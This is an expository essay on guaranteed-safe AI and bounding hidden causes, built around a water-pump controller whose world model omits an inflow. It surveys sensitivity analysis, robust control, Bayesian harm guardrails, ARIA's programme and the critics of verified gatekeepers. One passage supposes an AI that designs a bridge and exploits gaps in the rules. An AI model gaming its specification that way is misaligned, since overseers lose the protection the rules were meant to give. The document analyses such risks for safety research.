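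An E-value does not show whether a cause of that strength exists. *Causality or confounding?* describes an analysis in which women taking antidepressants had 1.41 times the usual risk of miscarriage, for an E-value of 2.17. Alcohol use could explain the whole association, because its links with antidepressant use and miscarriage both exceed 2.17. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* therefore recommends that researchers name possible confounders and compare the E-value with known associations.

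The same formula also bounds how much risk a hidden cause could conceal. If the logs showed excess pressure equally often at two pump settings, a cause with A and C both equal to 3.41 could hide a doubled risk at one of them. But judgements about which ratios are plausible do not carry over from medicine to machinery. With the pump at 3, the chance of exceeding the limit rises from almost zero when the side channel is nearly dry to almost one when the inflow is normal, so C is extremely large.

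Paul Rosenbaum's bounds limit only the link between the hidden variable and the treatment. They assume that two people with the same records differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor Γ. This Γ is closely related to the one used in the hormone study. If exactly one person in a matched pair smokes, the chance that it is a particular one of the two is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). Rosenbaum applied this to a study that paired heavy smokers with similar non-smokers. In 122 pairs exactly one person died of lung cancer, and in 110 of these it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect, the chance of a result this lopsided would be at most about 3% with Γ at 5 and about 10% with Γ at 6. A hidden factor could explain the deaths only if it raised the odds of smoking more than fivefold and also predicted almost perfectly which of the two died.

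### The Cinelli–Hazlett formula

Risk ratios are suited to outcomes that either happen or don't. For a regression slope like the pump's, the omitted-variable bias formula already gives the bias as γδ, where γ is the effect of the inflow on pressure and δ the slope of the inflow on pump setting. But nobody can judge the size of γ or δ for a variable without a name or units. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, replaced them with two shares of variance, known as partial R² values. For the pump,

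- R²_X is the share of the variance in pump setting that the hidden variable explains
- R²_Y is the share of the remaining variance in pressure that the hidden variable explains, after the pump setting has explained what it can.

Write sd(Y|X) for the standard deviation of pressure that remains after a straight-line fit on X, and sd(U|X) likewise for the inflow. By the ordinary algebra of regression,

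|γ| = √R²_Y × sd(Y|X) / sd(U|X)

|δ| = √R²_X × sd(U) / sd(X)

and sd(U|X) equals sd(U) × √(1 − R²_X). When we multiply γ by δ, sd(U) cancels, and with it the units of the hidden variable:

|bias| = √( R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X) ) × sd(Y|X) / sd(X)

If the model contains other recorded variables, we first adjust every quantity for them. The formula needs no assumption about how the hidden variable is distributed or how the operators chose their settings, and it covers several confounders acting together.

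The inflow explains 0.25/0.26, or 96%, of the variance in pump setting. It also reduces the unexplained variance in pressure by 90%, from 0.10 to 0.01. The formula gives √(0.90 × 25) × 0.316 = 1.5, which is exactly the pump model's bias.

The engineers don't know these shares, but they can ask how large the shares would have to be to cause trouble. At a setting of 3, the mean pressure reaches the limit of 4 if the true slope is 1.33, which means a bias of 0.83. If the hidden variable explains the same share s on both sides, then

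s² / (1 − s) = 0.83² / 0.10 = 6.9

and s is about 89%. Even a variable that explained all of the remaining pressure would need to explain 87% of the pump setting.

Cinelli and Hazlett's *robustness value* is the share of the unexplained variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to bring an estimated effect down to zero. For the pump it is 77%. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) reports a robustness value of only 4.2% for the apparent harm from right heart catheterisation in critically ill patients. By comparison, the pump model looks extremely robust, and an auditor could easily dismiss a hidden cause that explains 89% of what the operators did.

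But when an operator compensates for the inflow, the inflow becomes a strong confounder, because the more closely someone responds to a disturbance, the more of their behaviour it explains. We should expect confounders this strong when a machine takes over from skilled operators who could see something missing from the logs, though such confounders would be surprising in a hospital.

The 89% is also too high for a certificate, which has to limit the chance of exceeding 4 and not just the mean. The hidden cause adds scatter as well as bias because the operators no longer cancel it. If the specification allows one violation in 1,000 readings, a hidden cause that explains 65% on each side is enough to violate it. If it allows one in a million, 50% is enough.

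Recent work has extended the formula to more situations. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts it to treatments assigned to whole groups. A water company that changed its pumping policy station by station could use this version, in which the shares refer to differences between stations. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound with the same product form for the correlation that remains between two variables after an imperfect adjustment. The bound holds for any distribution and does not require a linear model.

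### Bounded model error in control engineering

In robust control, engineers model a system as a best guess plus an unknown error of bounded size, and design the controller to work for every error within that bound.

Suppose the pump controller reads the pressure gauge every minute and changes the setting by k times the gap between actual and target pressure. If the pump's effect is g, each correction multiplies the gap by 1 − kg, so the gap shrinks towards zero when kg is between 0 and 2. Engineers who trust the slope of 0.5 would choose k = 2, which should remove the whole gap in one step. With the true slope of 2, the gap triples and changes sign every minute.

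If they instead allow for any g between 0.5 and 2, they can choose k = 0.8. The multiplier then lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the gap shrinks by at least 40% a minute for any g in that range. The controller also compensates for the inflow without measuring it, as long as the inflow changes slowly. However, the response is slower than the one-step correction that the original model predicted.

The limit on g does not cover timing errors. If the gauge reading arrives a minute late, the loop is stable only when kg is below 1. With k = 0.8 and g = 2, oscillations grow by about 26% a minute. Engineers call such delays and lags unmodelled dynamics, and usually set a limit on them that is tight for slow changes and loose for fast ones.

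The danger is greater when the controller keeps learning. In the late 1970s researchers proved that several adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters while running, were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, a number that determines how the plant responds to very fast inputs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what could happen when that assumption failed, using a simulation of a simple plant that responds over about a second, plus a much faster, well-damped component that the controller's model omitted.

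When the target contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, where the plant's response lagged by half a cycle, the controller's parameters grew until the system became unstable. With a sine wave at 8 radians per second, the system stayed stable. But when the target was constant and a disturbance at 8 radians per second affected the output, the output seemed to settle while one parameter drifted steadily until the system became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delayed the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found the same drift in every system they analysed with a constant target, at every disturbance frequency they tried.

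Karl Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, published a reply alongside the paper. He argued that a constant target contains only enough information to determine one parameter, so a controller that adjusts two can drift along a line of equally good fits. He proposed making sure that the input varies enough at low frequencies and, when it does not, adding small perturbations or switching the adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that this could help, but warned that such a system may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. They advised using the existing algorithms only where a known stable controller could take over.

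*Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, notes that finding practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after this exchange. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, offers a solution for linear plants whose internal state the controller can measure. Their algorithm keeps the adapting parameters inside a fixed boundary, which prevents unlimited drift.

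Robust control also needs someone to choose the size of the error. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, wrote that no theory existed for choosing it systematically. One difficulty is that an engineer can often attribute the same discrepancy entirely to noise or entirely to a fault in the model. Their test checks whether some combination of noise and model error, each within its limit, could have produced the recorded data exactly. If none could, the data invalidate the model. Otherwise the model is consistent with that experiment, but another may still invalidate it, so Smith and Doyle conclude that a model can never be validated.

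In a simple version for the pump, the engineers might allow noise of up to 1 in either direction and a slope error of up to 0.5. Almost every entry in the old logs fits with no slope error. A single reading of 6 at a setting of 3 would invalidate the model, because it would need a slope of at least 1.67, but no such reading exists until the controller takes over.

### Allowing for every behaviour in a set

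In formal methods, engineers often verify a nondeterministic model, which permits several next states from each state without assigning them probabilities. The model is a sound over-approximation if the behaviours it permits include everything the real system can do. Any safety property that holds for all the permitted behaviours then holds for the real system. A violation in the model may be a false alarm, because the real system might never behave that way.

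Bounding works well for software. From the fact that a variable lies between 0 and 10, a verifier can derive that twice the variable lies between 0 and 20. A theorem can guarantee that the permitted behaviours include the real ones, because the meaning of the program's text determines what the program can do. Engineers have no such text for a pipe network, so they need physical grounds for believing that the behaviours they permit include the real ones.

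Suppose they let the pressure lie anywhere within 1 of the model's prediction, which covers 99.8% of the log entries, and then triple this margin to 3 to be safe. The widened model permits a pressure of up to 4.5 at a setting of 3, so the verifier rejects the original policy. But it still certifies a setting of 2, where the predicted pressure of 1 plus the margin equals the limit. If the controller held the pump at 2, the real pressure would exceed the limit half the time.

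One great advantage of a margin on pressure is that it covers causes the engineers cannot name or even express. They could add one even to a model written in the language for closed pipe networks. It would not protect against harm to something the model leaves out altogether, such as water quality.

Peter Walley and others developed imprecise probability, which works with sets of probability distributions and reports the lowest and highest probability of an event. This is a common way to represent Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability is justified. Dalrymple and colleagues allow such sets in a world model. If the pump's effect could be anything from 0 to 2, the chance of exceeding the limit at a setting of 3 ranges from practically zero to about 90%. A cautious verifier uses the higher figure, and more logs like the old ones would not lower it.

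Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning built on similar sets. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing it in 2020 for agents whose surroundings are too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. A hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify how the pump behaves but let the inflow vary in any way within certain limits. The true distribution must still lie inside one of the sets, but no hypothesis has to specify it fully.

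### Bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm from it. The paper compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If every member considers an action safe, it is safe, whereas a majority vote could overrule the member who is right.

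The guardrail ranks theories by their posterior probability, which is their probability given the data. To exclude the less plausible theories, it keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

The guarantee holds because, if the data come from the true theory, the probability that the theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the guardrail keeps that theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it keeps the theory, the true probability of harm is no higher than the guardrail's bound.

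In the earlier example, the engineer gives a 10% chance to a hidden inflow, and the logs never change that probability. To have 95% confidence in the guarantee, the engineer needs α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The inflow theory easily passes that threshold, so the guardrail calculates a 90% risk at a setting of 3 and rejects the action. Averaging over the two theories would give a risk of only 9%. In this case, the method is safe even though the data cannot distinguish the theories.

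If the engineer had never thought of a hidden inflow, the prior for one would be zero and the guardrail's risk estimate would be near 10⁻¹⁵. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Otherwise, the learner may converge on the nearest wrong theory, as Berk's theorem describes. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future versions might use partial theories, like people's cautious stories about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

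The guardrail can also be too cautious to be useful. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so 95% confidence requires α below about one in 20,000. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. For actions with a true harm probability of one half, a large α usually led it to underestimate the danger. A simpler bound in the same paper divides by δ times the prior of the true theory, and can exceed 1, which rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

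### Choosing the size of the bound

All these methods replace the assumption that nothing is missing with an assumption about how much a missing cause could matter. Critics object that the data do not support the second assumption any better than the first. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) proves that, whatever the data, both shares in the Cinelli–Hazlett formula can take any value from 0 up to but not including 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that there are many ways to define the strength of a hidden variable relative to the recorded ones, each leading to a different robustness check. Even with one definition, someone has to choose a cutoff for what counts as robust. In a worked example in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022), some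 of the conclusions about robustness depend mainly on this cutoff.

The usual answer is to compare the hidden variable with recorded ones. Cinelli and Hazlett show that a common way of doing this is flawed and offer a formal replacement. But these comparisons usually assume that the hidden variable is unrelated to the recorded ones, which is often hard to defend. They can also fail when the hidden variable has a much stronger influence than any recorded one. Electricity price explains about 4% of the variance in pump setting. A cautious auditor might allow for a hidden cause that explains ten times as much of that variance and all of the remaining variance in pressure. The pump's effect would then be at most 0.75, and the chance of exceeding the limit at a setting of 3 would be about 1 in 140,000. The real chance is 90%. The auditor's estimate is far too low because the operators responded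 to the unrecorded inflow much more strongly than to any recorded variable.

A wide bound causes the opposite problem. The table below shows what the company could certify if it allowed one violation in 1,000 readings and assumed that a hidden cause explained up to a given share on both sides.

| Largest share explained | Largest possible pump effect | Worst-case chance of exceeding 4 at X = 3 | Highest setting certified |
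|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.0 |
| 50% | 0.72 | about one in a million | 3.9 |
| 75% | 0.97 | about 3% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.40 | about 58% | 0.75 |
| 96% | 2.02 | about 91% | none |

Above about 94%, where the real inflow lies, the company cannot certify any fixed setting, including the normal one. If it stopped at 90%, the real pressure at the certified setting of 0.75 would exceed the limit about 5% of the time, 50 times as often as promised, even though stopping there would look very cautious.

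Defenders of bounding can reply that an explicit number is better than a hidden assumption of zero, because other people can argue with it. The smoking debate changed once Fisher's supporters needed a factor nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, rather than just any factor. Milo Schield, a statistics educator, quotes the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke's caution that this showed such a factor was hard to think of, not that it was impossible. For the pump, the reply works only if someone asks the right people. An auditor who considers 89% absurd will sign the certificate unless they ask how the operators chose their settings. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists how to make meaningful use of such knowledge as an open problem.

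Knowing the direction of the bias can also make a wide bound usable. If the company knew the operators were compensating for something, it could rule out pump effects below 0.5. A setting of −0.4 would then pass even with the bound at 96%, though it might not deliver enough water.

A better option is to change the policy instead of the setting. The table covers only controllers that do not use the gauge. The feedback controller with k = 0.8 is stable for any pump effect between 0 and 2.5 if its readings arrive on time, so it can tolerate a hidden cause that rules out every fixed setting. The company would still need evidence that the effect is below 2.5, and the ten-day trial with random nudges could provide some. The trial's estimate, plus or minus two standard errors, gives a range of roughly 1.25 to 2.75, which is slightly too wide for k = 0.8, but a controller with k = 0.7 would be stable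 across that range.

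## What guaranteed-safe AI claims about its world models, and the objections

A controller that tolerates any pump effect below 2.5 still depends on a claim about the pipes. In guaranteed-safe AI, whoever builds the world model must justify that claim. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe only if its world model covers all the relevant effects.

Two controllers can therefore have equally valid proofs when only one is guaranteed safe, because the other's model omits a cause. The certified pump controller has a correct proof but fails the coverage condition.

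Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that modellers can meet the condition for unknown unknowns, hazards nobody involved has thought of. They warn that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and want designers to represent how uncertain each part of the model is. They also want people to be able to audit the model, or monitor it while the system runs.

### Six levels of world model

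Their scale ranks ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table applies the scale to the pump.

| Level | What serves as the world model | What could still be missing | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | The inflow | Nobody, until the pressure rises |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The inflow, because the simulator reproduces the logs | Someone who runs a trial on the real pump |
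| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they have written themselves | Any cause absent from both sets of models | Someone who writes a model with a side channel |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Any cause the experts do not think of | An expert who knows the site |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | Facts about the site | Someone who inspects the pipes |
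| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing, but few useful specifications qualify | Nobody needs to |

At level 0, a controller might learn to copy the operators' settings without observing the side channel. It would use each setting as often as they did, but on the wrong days, and the pressure would exceed the limit about once in 18 readings.

The level 2 test checks whether the generator assigns enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. It can expose a generator that has missed something people already know. But the only human-made model of this pump is the engineers' own, with its slope of 0.5, so a generator that makes the same omission would pass.

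Level 3 is the first level that requires people to read the whole model. The auditor might be a hydraulic engineer who has never visited the station and sees nothing wrong with the equation. The operators know about the side channel, but the company may not count them as experts.

At level 4, a proof shows that the model allows everything the underlying physics allows. That rules out mistakes about the laws of nature, as long as the system stays where those laws are known to be accurate. But the laws of physics do not determine whether a particular pipe has a side channel. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics leaves out initial conditions, such as the state of human cells, which people must infer from observation. They still place hand-built models of known or controllable settings, such as aircraft, at level 4 or 5, although engineers who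 write a model by hand can also forget a side channel.

Level 5 avoids the problem by assuming nothing about the world, so a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not what happens as a result. It can verify that the controller never chooses a setting above 3, but not that the pressure stays below 4, because that isn't true in every possible world. Designers can mix levels in one system, such as level 5 for the sensors and a lower level for people, but a guarantee about pressure would still depend on the weakest part of the model it uses.

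### Sound but not complete

A common first objection is that no model matches the world closely enough to support a guarantee. Defenders reply that safety requires a model to be sound, but not complete. In formal methods, a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. For example, a model that implies only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50. The model gives no exact temperature, but it is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt.

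Defenders use the same reasoning to answer the objection that nobody will soon have the data to simulate a person exactly. Critics note that Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, but defenders reply that only exact predictions need exact starting data. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check every one.

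Making the model sound limits how high the engineers can set the pump. Suppose they know about the side channel and the pump's true effect but refuse to guess the inflow. They allow it to be anywhere within 1.5 of normal, which covers about 99.7% of readings. The inflow alone could then add 4.5 to the pressure. Even ignoring the small disturbances, the highest setting they could certify is −0.25, because 2 × (−0.25) + 4.5 = 4. The model is sound for those readings, but the company might not get enough water.

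The engineers could leave the inflow's value open only because they had named the inflow. To allow for a cause they have not named, they would have to add a margin, like those in the previous section, to the pressure itself. Defenders are right that a sound model need not be complete in the formal sense, and it can be vague about every cause. But it must still meet the demanding requirement of allowing for every cause that could lead to a violation.

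They also cite a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but adding three springs to the simulation was enough for the robot to beat most people. Defenders acknowledge that this abstraction has no certified error bound. The example is evidence that simple models can support good performance, but not that engineers can build sound ones.

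### Writing the assumptions down

Any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to guarantee some property, presumably nobody can guarantee it any other way. When assumptions are explicit, regulators and the public can also challenge them, as they do in other safety-critical industries.

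This argument works well for wrong assumptions but less well for missing causes. An auditor who reads that pressure is 0.5X plus normally distributed scatter can question the 0.5 or the distribution. But the assumption that failed was that no other cause varied with the pump setting, and the engineers never wrote it down because it never occurred to them. If a rule required every model to state that assumption, the statement would appear in good and bad models alike. A specific statement such as "all the water in this pipe comes through the pump" is more useful, because any operator would object to it.

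Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the worst loss-of-control scenarios. But a planner only has to be right about the plan it follows, and it can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee must cover everything the policy might encounter. The operators, for example, kept the pressure safe for years without a model that anyone could have certified.

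Defenders consider the method best for systems that science understands well and that are not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains. They do not recommend it for chatbots, or where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. The pump's certificate failed because of one fact about the site and one habit of its operators, even though pumping water seems an ideal candidate for the method. People can understand a domain well in general and still know too little about a particular system within it.

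Critics object that supporters of guaranteed-safe AI point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to powerful general AI to argue that they are needed. Defenders answer that the benefits of many narrow applications would add up, and that securing software and infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI or a malicious person could do.

### The objection that the problem has only moved

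In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification that states them, the program that implements it, and reality. Errors can enter at each step. A world model does not remove the gap between the program and reality, because the developer still has to convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing the harms people worry about and asking why each would or would not happen.

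Moving the problem from the neural network to an equation can still make it easier, because people can check a short equation against a pipe network more easily than they can check a neural network, and they can reuse the equation for the next controller. When checking it, they are more likely to mention another source of water if asked "What could push the pressure above 4?" than if asked "Is the slope really 0.5?" But threat modelling has the same basic weakness as a world model, since it covers only the threats that somebody thinks of.

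Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can reason formally about a model with billions of parameters. Guaranteed-safe AI does not require this, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow any AI system to propose an output, as long as the verifier approves it before it has any effect. That makes the accuracy of the world model even more important.

Other critics stress that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical machines. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. By one estimate, software errors account for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

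Defenders reply that engineers already get dependable results from simplified models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows every rule in the engineers' handbook. But engineers learned about some causes their models had left out, such as oscillation in the wind, from bridges that fell. The rules were also written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out, and an AI searching for the cheapest design that meets them might exploit the same gaps by accident.

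The two sides also disagree about how much detail a model needs. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and six people died in the collapse. Defenders regard this as a hazard that better design methods should have covered. A sceptic answers that a circuit diagram doesn't represent power supply failures, while a model built from basic physics would be impossible to compute. Modellers have to choose a level of detail between the two, and that choice determines which failures the model can represent.

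Finally, a proof has to apply to the actual machine. Ammann lists this as an open problem, because people who did not produce the proof need good reason to believe that it does. Cryptographic signatures can link a proof to a controller's code, but not to a set of pipes. If the company copied a valid certificate from a station without a side channel, every signature would still verify.

### A virus and every protein on a cell

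Both sides use DNA synthesis machines as a test case. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a system that would reject any sequence someone could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

Hatfield-Dodds says a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they do not really know what it does. Other critics argue that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

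Defenders have proposed a shortcut that needs no such simulation:

1. List every protein that the virus's genes encode, and every protein on the outer membrane of human cells.
2. Model each pair together in a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres.
3. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, conclude that the virus cannot infect humans.

The check is deliberately too strict and rejects some useful gene therapies. In the longer term, its supporters imagine developing antibodies against every protein that helps a virus enter cells, refusing to synthesise sequences for which no antibody works, and monitoring the environment for the rest. They admit this is beyond current abilities and offer it as an illustration.

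The example illustrates over-approximation well, because one small calculation replaces simulating years of illness. But the argument depends on having a complete list of routes into a cell, and known viruses use routes that a literal version would miss.

| Route to harm | Would the check cover it? |
|---|---|
| One viral protein gets the virus in by binding to one membrane protein | Yes, if the model of binding is accurate |
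| The virus attaches to a sugar on the cell, as influenza does | Not if the model contains only proteins |
| Several viral proteins must act together, as in herpes simplex | Only if any binding counts as dangerous, even without entry |
| The virus gets into immune cells by attaching to an antibody, as dengue can | No, because the antibody is not part of the membrane |
| The virus mutates after synthesis | Only for the variants someone has checked |
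| Someone uses a gene-editing tool to put the sequence into cells | No |
| The sequence encodes a toxin, or a virus that attacks crops | No, because no virus has to enter a human cell |

Some of these gaps are easy to close once somebody names them. For example, the modellers could add sugars and antibodies to the list. Combinations are harder to cover. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells display 3,000, there are 90,000 pairs of one viral and one human protein to check. Checking every pair of viral proteins against every pair of human ones would mean about two billion cases.

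To show that the list is complete, the modellers would need an argument that every route to harm passes through something they have checked. They have the start of one for infection, since a virus must get its genetic material across a cell's membrane. But they would still have to list everything on the membrane, in every type of cell and every person, and every way across it, including through damage or with outside help. Harm in general has no single barrier to check. The modellers could narrow the specification to "this virus cannot enter a healthy human cell unaided", but that would leave out the toxins and the crops.

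The water company is in a better position because the wall of its pipe lets water in only through openings. Someone who inspected the whole pipe could list every inflow, including the side channel. That list would not include every other cause of high pressure.

Supporters of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal say it was much simpler than critics suppose. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would be proven to make only those. An unknown pathogen would be forbidden by default, whereas a list of banned pathogens would let it through. The proof about the machine would require no biology, but the board would still need to know a lot of biology, because it could approve a sequence without knowing one of its effects.

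### How ARIA's programme has changed

ARIA's programme, begun in 2024, aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. The programme would instead broaden its mathematical toolkit. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Ammann adds that £18 million moved to the toolkit and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become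 less likely.

After Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, the programme made cybersecurity its main application and cancelled a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, although existing projects were to run to their scheduled end. ARIA said this was because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. None of its stated reasons concerns missing causes, so the change should not be read as ARIA conceding that the critics were right about physical models.

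But it does move the work to software, where the program's text leaves less room for missing causes and AI can now produce proofs at scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An engineer can see exactly where that guarantee stops, which is rarely possible with a model of pipes.

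ARIA is also paying for attacks on verified products. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for teams that build cybersecurity products, which AI will verify and a red team will try to break into. Paying for these attacks makes sense only if a verified product might still be vulnerable.

The May 2026 thesis gives human auditors a larger role. Ammann wants tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and tools that help people express knowledge that is unspoken or spread among several parties. The water company needed the second kind of tool, because a search for counterexamples within the pump model would never find a side channel that the model does not contain. A tool that interviewed the operators might find it. One project in Ammann's programme, on pharmaceutical supply chains, included interviews with more than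 80 people who work in them.

The clearest concession concerns scientific models, such as those of climate, epidemics and economies. Ammann writes that these may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency" because their causal structure is uncertain. Correctness would mean that a policy meets its specification in a model that people trust to describe the world. Consistency presumably means that the parts of a model do not contradict each other or the evidence. The aim in these fields is to make models easier to audit and use, not to certify an AI that acts on its own.

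For the pump, slopes of 0.5 and 2 both fit the logs, so a consistency check would accept either. The check would become useful after the ten-day trial, because the engineers' model cannot fit both the logs and the trial results. A consistency check can therefore reveal an omission, but only once there are datasets that the omission affects differently.

Ammann still hopes to certify a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as a single control system, and to represent both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams' ultimate goal is still to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains".

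### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Both sides accept that a certificate holds only relative to its model, and both want to combine several methods. They disagree on one factual question, whether complicated physical systems have models that are sound and still permit useful actions. Some critics consider the idea that such models exist absurd, though they would welcome a demonstration that they are wrong. A plant that ran for years within certified limits and did its job well would be strong evidence for the defenders' view. The cancelled funding round might have led to such a plant sooner.

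Defenders and critics also disagree about whether AI will help as much with modelling as it has with proving. An AI can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether a proof is valid, but it has no comparable way to find out whether a model has left out a cause. Defenders expect AI assistants to help experts write models and find gaps in them, while critics point out that human experts have spent millions of hours on the same modelling problems. The 123 libraries provide evidence about proving, but little about modelling pipes or cells.

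People also disagree about how much of the danger from AI arises in systems with a boundary that someone can inspect, such as a pipe or a computer program. A collection of narrow guarantees could prevent a great deal of harm if most of the danger arises there, but not if most of it comes through persuasion, new biology or other open-ended routes.

The disagreement about threat modelling would be the easiest to settle. Researchers could take a plant whose workings they know, remove one cause from its model, and give the resulting equations to half a group of auditors. The other half would get a description of the plant and a list of accidents to explain. The researchers could then count how many auditors in each half named the missing cause.

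## Whether human and AI critics can name a missing variable

No one can tell from the pump's logs that there is a side channel, but a critic who knows how water companies work might suggest one. How much a safety case can rely on critics depends on how often they think of the right variable and whether anyone can check their suggestions.

### What people overlook

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a model leaves out. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible reasons a car would not start into branches. People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should have put about 47% under "all other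 problems", but their average was 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

Almost everyone in the second group must have known that cars have ignition systems, but they failed to think of them when the diagram omitted them. An auditor who reads the pump equation is in the same position, and so are the operators if the engineers ask them whether the equation looks right.

Teams that search for hazards systematically also miss many. In 2014 Henry Potts and colleagues compared two standard methods at a clinic for patients taking anticoagulants, holding a workshop for each on the same day. One workshop listed 61 hazards and the other 72, but each found fewer than half of the hazards on the other's list. Neither list overlapped much with the problems found in staff interviews and earlier incident investigations. This was a single clinic, and the overlap depends partly on how finely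 each list divides its hazards, but neither list was close to complete.

### Choosing among recorded variables

An omission is easiest to find when somebody has recorded the variable and the model simply doesn't use it. Li and colleagues automated the search for such faults in CriticAL, which they built in 2024 using GPT-4 Turbo. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the dataset, the names of its columns and the program that defines the statistical model. It does not see the data.
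2. It writes several test statistics as short Python functions, each aimed at something the statistical model might get wrong.
3. The system runs a posterior predictive check with each statistic, using data simulated from the fitted model, and gets a p-value.
4. It corrects the p-values for the number of tests and discards the statistics that are not significant.
5. The language model explains each remaining fault in words, so that a person or another language model can revise the statistical model.

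The language model only suggests where to look for faults in the formal model. Simulations then test whether the data disagree with the formal model there, so they will usually rule out a fault that the language model hallucinated.

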